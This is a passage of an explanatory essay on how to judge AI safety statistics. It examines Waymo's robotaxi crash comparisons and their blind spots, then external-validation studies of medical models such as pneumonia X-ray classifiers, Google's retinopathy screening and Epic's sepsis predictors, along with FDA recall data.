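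Operators write the accounts of their own crashes, which may affect such results. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but a language model's classifications of the written accounts matched in only seven. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the recorded contacts. Teoh and colleagues took crash types and roles from the accounts, so their findings about who hit whom deserve more caution than their overall count.

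Waymo's record is not evidence that robotaxis in general are safe, and there is much less evidence about other operators. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ended driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but had no mileage from which to calculate a rate. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, used early mileage for San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo. They could say little about injuries because they had only about 750,000 driverless miles for Cruise and a million for Waymo.

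### Harm and danger without a crash

Crash rates leave out incidents that don't end in a crash, such as a near miss or a car driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. They also leave out cases where a car enters a closed lane and leaves it safely, as several of Waymo's did before California's freeway ban. The miles driven in all these cases still count towards the total mileage.

Crash rates also leave out the harm a robotaxi causes by blocking the way. If a stationary robotaxi delays an ambulance, the patient may suffer, but there is no crash to report. Waymo counts crashes in which someone hits its stopped car. But if two other vehicles collide while avoiding the car, its comparison with human drivers excludes the crash, because police data don't count vehicles that made no contact. Applying the same rule to robotaxis and human drivers is fair, but if robotaxis caused this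 kind of crash more often, the comparison would not show it.

When Waymo suspends service because of floods, its cars cannot crash. Human drivers' crashes in those floods remain in the benchmark, because the human mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers can't remove particular days. Suspending service protects people, but it also means that Waymo's crash rate covers only the conditions in which it chose to operate. Floods are probably too rare to change the overall rate much.

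A bigger omission is freeways, which both Waymo and IIHS left out. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. The 95% reduction therefore provides no direct evidence about the freeway service that California stopped.

Combining crash data from many software versions can hide a temporary fault. Suppose an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for nine weeks while the fleet drove two million miles a week. It would cause about 12 extra injury crashes, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 81%.

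An average can also hide poor performance in particular conditions. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents in most matched situations, but about five times as many at dawn or dusk and twice as many when turning. Their data mixed driverless systems with driver assistance, so the result may not apply to Waymo. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, but considers the two studies too different to compare directly.

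### Too few miles to judge deaths

In a release covering about 170 million miles, to the end of 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving over that distance would lead to

1.09 × 170/100 ≈ 1.85 deaths

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 16% chance (e^(−1.85)) of driving that far without a death, so even a record with no deaths would have been weak evidence that the fleet was safer. The national death rate has varied between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and at 1.4 the expected number of deaths would be 2.4.

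The human data that Teoh and colleagues used for comparable city streets, excluding freeways, include 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This figure counts vehicles, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. At that rate, we would expect 3.7 vehicles in fatal crashes over 170 million miles and six over Waymo's current 271 million.

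Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its comparison includes three crashes with serious injury or death, so between zero and three were fatal. The exact number matters because, if human drivers would have had six fatal crashes over the same mileage, an equally safe fleet would have less than a 2% chance of having at most one, but a 15% chance of having at most three. Six may also be too high, because Waymo drives mostly on slower streets. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of its crashes in the IIHS study, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

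One could instead assume that deaths have fallen as much as serious injuries, which would be reasonable if both have the same causes. But a rare fault might cause one terrible crash and few minor ones.

### Lower total harm or a warning of worse

One view is that edge-case failures are tolerable if the fleet does less harm overall. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said after the IIHS study that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles rather than overreact to "a single viral video". If Waymo's figures are roughly right, its cars have avoided about 55 serious crashes, and replacing them with human drivers because of the school-bus incidents would probably hurt more people than it protected.

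The failures of early 2026 did not coincide with a visible rise in serious crashes on city streets. Waymo's total reduction in such crashes was 92% in December 2025, 94% in March (Waymo, 2026) and 95% in June. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation model in which introducing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument supports a particular expansion only if the cars remain safer in the new places and on the new roads.

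The opposing view is that repeated violations are warnings of severe crashes too rare to have happened yet. California's DMV acted on something like this view when it banned Waymo from freeways over repeated incursions with no reported collision. The risk from such violations is

severe crashes per mile = violations per mile × chance that a violation leads to a severe crash

The second factor, the chance of a collision per violation, is almost unknown. Waymo's 12 school-bus citations involved no collisions, which at 95% confidence is consistent with a chance of up to 22%. The true chance is surely far lower, but 12 cases are too few to establish how much lower. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, as five did in the Austin incident. Waymo's violations indicate a greater danger than human driving only if they happen more often per bus encountered or are more dangerous than human drivers'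 violations.

The two views conflict less when applied to separate decisions. Crash totals are the better evidence for choosing between robotaxis and human drivers on city streets. A repeated violation matters more in deciding whether a robotaxi should keep operating with a fault that its owner could repair or avoid. A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still expose people to an unnecessary risk. California's order seems a reasonable use of both kinds of evidence. It let Waymo's service continue on ordinary streets but stopped it on freeways, where there was no adequate crash comparison to weigh against the violations.

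### Data that could settle the dispute

If a school district used cameras on its buses to count the vehicles that stopped as well as those that passed, it could directly compare violation rates per encounter for Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's sensor records could also show each car's speed and distance from the nearest child. Independent reviewers could then simulate the same passes with a child stepping out a second earlier, and estimate how many would have ended in a collision.

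Researchers could also test whether software versions with more violations per encounter have more injury crashes per mile. At Waymo's current rate, a version that drove 20 million miles would have about 13 injury crashes, so a comparison between two such versions could only just detect a doubling of the rate. If violations did not predict injury crashes across many versions, they would be less convincing as a general warning, although a particular violation might still lead to a rare disaster.

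These tests require data that regulators do not routinely collect. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. Researchers would also need data on road type and periods of suspended service to match human driving more closely. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that Waymo's cars were safer "on a limited scale" but that the present system could not continuously monitor a large expansion. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reports closer to the threshold for police reports. This makes comparisons with human drivers easier but excludes some minor contacts that might have given early warning of a fault.

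## Medical models outside the hospitals that trained them

Hospitals record which patients turned out to have a disease, so researchers can run one model at several sites and count its errors at each. Testing a model at sites or on people other than those its developers used is called external validation. This kind of testing is harder for robotaxis, because few outsiders can count how often one met a hazard and handled it well.

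### Seven patients and four measures

Suppose a model scores seven patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It alerts staff at any score of 50 or more.

| Patient | Sepsis? | Score | Alert? | Patients without sepsis who score lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90 | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| B | Yes | 60 | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| C | Yes | 30 | No | 2 of 4 |
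| D | No | 70 | Yes | – |
| E | No | 40 | No | – |
| F | No | 20 | No | – |
| G | No | 10 | No | – |

Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, is the share of sick patients who trigger an alert, here two of three. Specificity is the share of the other patients who don't trigger one, here three of four. The positive predictive value, or precision, is two of three. Lowering the threshold to 30 would raise sensitivity to 100% but cut specificity to 50%.

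The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. If every sick patient is paired with every patient who isn't sick, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score. The last column adds up to 9 of 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with about 1% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department.

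A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone and 0.815 on Indiana's. AUC measures how often a model ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without, and the combined figure is higher because in most of these pairs the X-ray with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia in the combined test, but only about 20% of those without. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with all of Mount Sinai's above all of NIH's, would give an AUC of 0.861.

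A model could easily learn this shortcut. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, but the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of an image alone.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia models were using which hospital an X-ray came from to make their predictions. They built training sets that had the same overall rate of pneumonia but split the cases differently between the two hospitals.

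| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at those two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. This is good evidence that the link between hospital and diagnosis caused the drop, although Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so its figures are rough. With the full data, the model trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than the models trained on either one, though the confidence intervals overlap. The results therefore don't show that developers should avoid combining data from different hospitals. The experiment was a simulation, so no patient was at risk.

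A model can also perform worse on other patients at the hospital where it was trained. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that the AUC of a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second group of patients from the same institution. Data collection for the second group continued for almost a year after collection for the first had ended.

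### Eye photographs taken in a hurry

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, required better photographs than clinics could always take. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) found this problem when they observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, Google had trained the system on high-resolution images, while nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. The system rejected over a fifth of the images, and those patients had to come back another time.

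Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but it may leave disease undiagnosed, and accuracy figures can omit those cases. Suppose a system detects 97% of disease in the photographs it accepts and rejects 20% of all photographs. If none of the patients with rejected photographs returns, the programme finds only 78% of the disease.

Accuracy results have been good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 patients from more than 600,000 whom Google's system had screened. For severe disease or worse, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The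 system graded the cases it missed as moderate disease, so none of those patients was told they had no disease.

Developers may not have solved the problem of poor photographs. Google now advises, in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, that training data should reflect the variety of real patients and images. But a Temple University study in Philadelphia found that photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*. Screening is most useful in places without eye specialists, but the photographs may also be worst there.

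### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, trained its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

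Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's chosen threshold, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%. The model therefore caught about 840 of 2,552 sepsis cases and missed about 1,710, while raising alerts for about 6,100 patients without sepsis. It classified about 80% of patients correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have been right about 93% of the time. MedCity News (2021) mistook the AUC for the share of patients classified correctly, and so reported 63%.

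New patients were part of the reason, but so was the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used a clinical definition. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, much as the skin-lesion model relied on surgical ink. The model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Doctors everywhere give antibiotics for sepsis, so a model with this shortcut could pass an external validation and still be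 useless. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, where a model may learn to recognise the tube used to treat the condition.

Sites other than Michigan have also tested the Epic sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

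### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different kind of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own past patients. Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, also led the largest test of the new version, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). His team followed 227,091 hospital encounters after four health systems had switched to it, and compared the sites at whatever threshold gave each a sensitivity of 60%.

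| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | AUC before clinicians showed suspicion | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and at most 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The fourth column includes only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a lactate test. The small drop in that column suggests that the new version depends much less on doctors' suspicions.

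The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely borrow one from another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The patient mix matters too. If s is sensitivity, c is specificity and π is the share of patients with sepsis, then

positive predictive value = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, about half of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had it.

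Even the improved model's scores are unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a result was available. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model's sensitivity at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. Some of them may have been so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would have added nothing.

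Every site had trained the model on its own patients, so the study by Wong and colleagues tested it on new people but not at new hospitals, and doesn't show how it would perform without local training. Local training should reduce the mismatch between hospitals, but the model may still rely on local shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, for example, a network could always distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could use where an X-ray was taken as a clue to the diagnosis.

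Fixes also reach hospitals more slowly than they reach a robotaxi fleet, which one company can update in two weeks. In August 2025, nearly three years after the new version came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the old version.

Some other sepsis tools have also held up at new sites. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports an AUC of 0.81 in external validation for a product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised.

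### Patients who are few in the data

Wong and colleagues also checked the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major sign that these characteristics themselves affected it.

This is reassuring about large differences, but less so about moderate ones. MetroHealth had 103,818 encounters, but only 30 involved Asian patients with sepsis. If the model's true sensitivity for them were 60%, chance could easily produce a measured value from 43% to 77%. Combining the hospitals' data would help, but each hospital had trained its own copy of the model, so the combined figure would mix results from four somewhat different models. The researchers also didn't report separate results for groups defined by illness, such as cancer patients, for whom the old version may have performed worst.

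Outsiders have even less information about most other products. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* looked at 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Thirteen of those 43 had a reported clinical study. One of those studies gave results by sex and two gave results by age.

### Recalls of devices without clinical studies

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires the manufacturer to show that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require prospective testing on patients. If such testing catches faults in devices before they are sold, devices that skipped it should be recalled more often.

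*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

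*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices from the same FDA list, so its result isn't an independent confirmation.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The threefold difference shrank after adjustment. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference. Ren and colleagues still describe this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the effect was real. They estimate that a typical device with no reported safety problems has a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it has no study and a 3.7% chance if it has one, again with wide intervals.

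The two analyses adjusted for different things. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, so hardware faults may account for part of their result. Ren and colleagues did, but they also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If poor validation leads to more problems that then lead to recalls, this second adjustment removes some of the effect they were looking for. The true effect may well lie between the two estimates.

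Recalls are also an imprecise measure of failure outside the training conditions. Some are for physical hazards, and a manufacturer may fix a fault in an ordinary update that doesn't count as a recall. People have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device, which might help explain why public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92% of the recalls.

### Lower accuracy and measured harm

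None of these studies shows that a model's errors at a new site injured patients. The sepsis studies count missed cases and false alerts, and the recall studies count recalls. The title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes the same lack of outcome testing across the whole American market.

Clinicians back up the model much as drivers back up automation, so a missed alert harms a patient only if the clinician also misses the illness, or recognises it later than they would have without the model. At Michigan, the old model identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed, according to MedCity News. That made it a poor safety net, but patients were not necessarily worse off than they would have been with no model. They would be worse off if staff took the absence of an alert to mean that a patient didn't have sepsis, or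 if thousands of false alerts led staff to ignore the correct ones, and an AUC measures neither effect.

The benefits of the new version are just as uncertain. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis, depending on the site. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Multiplying these figures would not give a reliable estimate of lives saved, because staff may not act on an alert when most alerts are false. At the four sites, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

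Comparing published figures requires similar care. MetroHealth's AUC is 0.92 when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.83 for the same patients when every score during a stay counts separately. Few hospitals publish figures, and those that do often have research teams who can spot and correct a poor local fit, so published results may be better than typical ones.

The records also miss the cases where harm is most likely. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the clinicians both missed a case and nobody ever treated it, the study recorded the patient as not having sepsis and counted the lack of an alert as correct.
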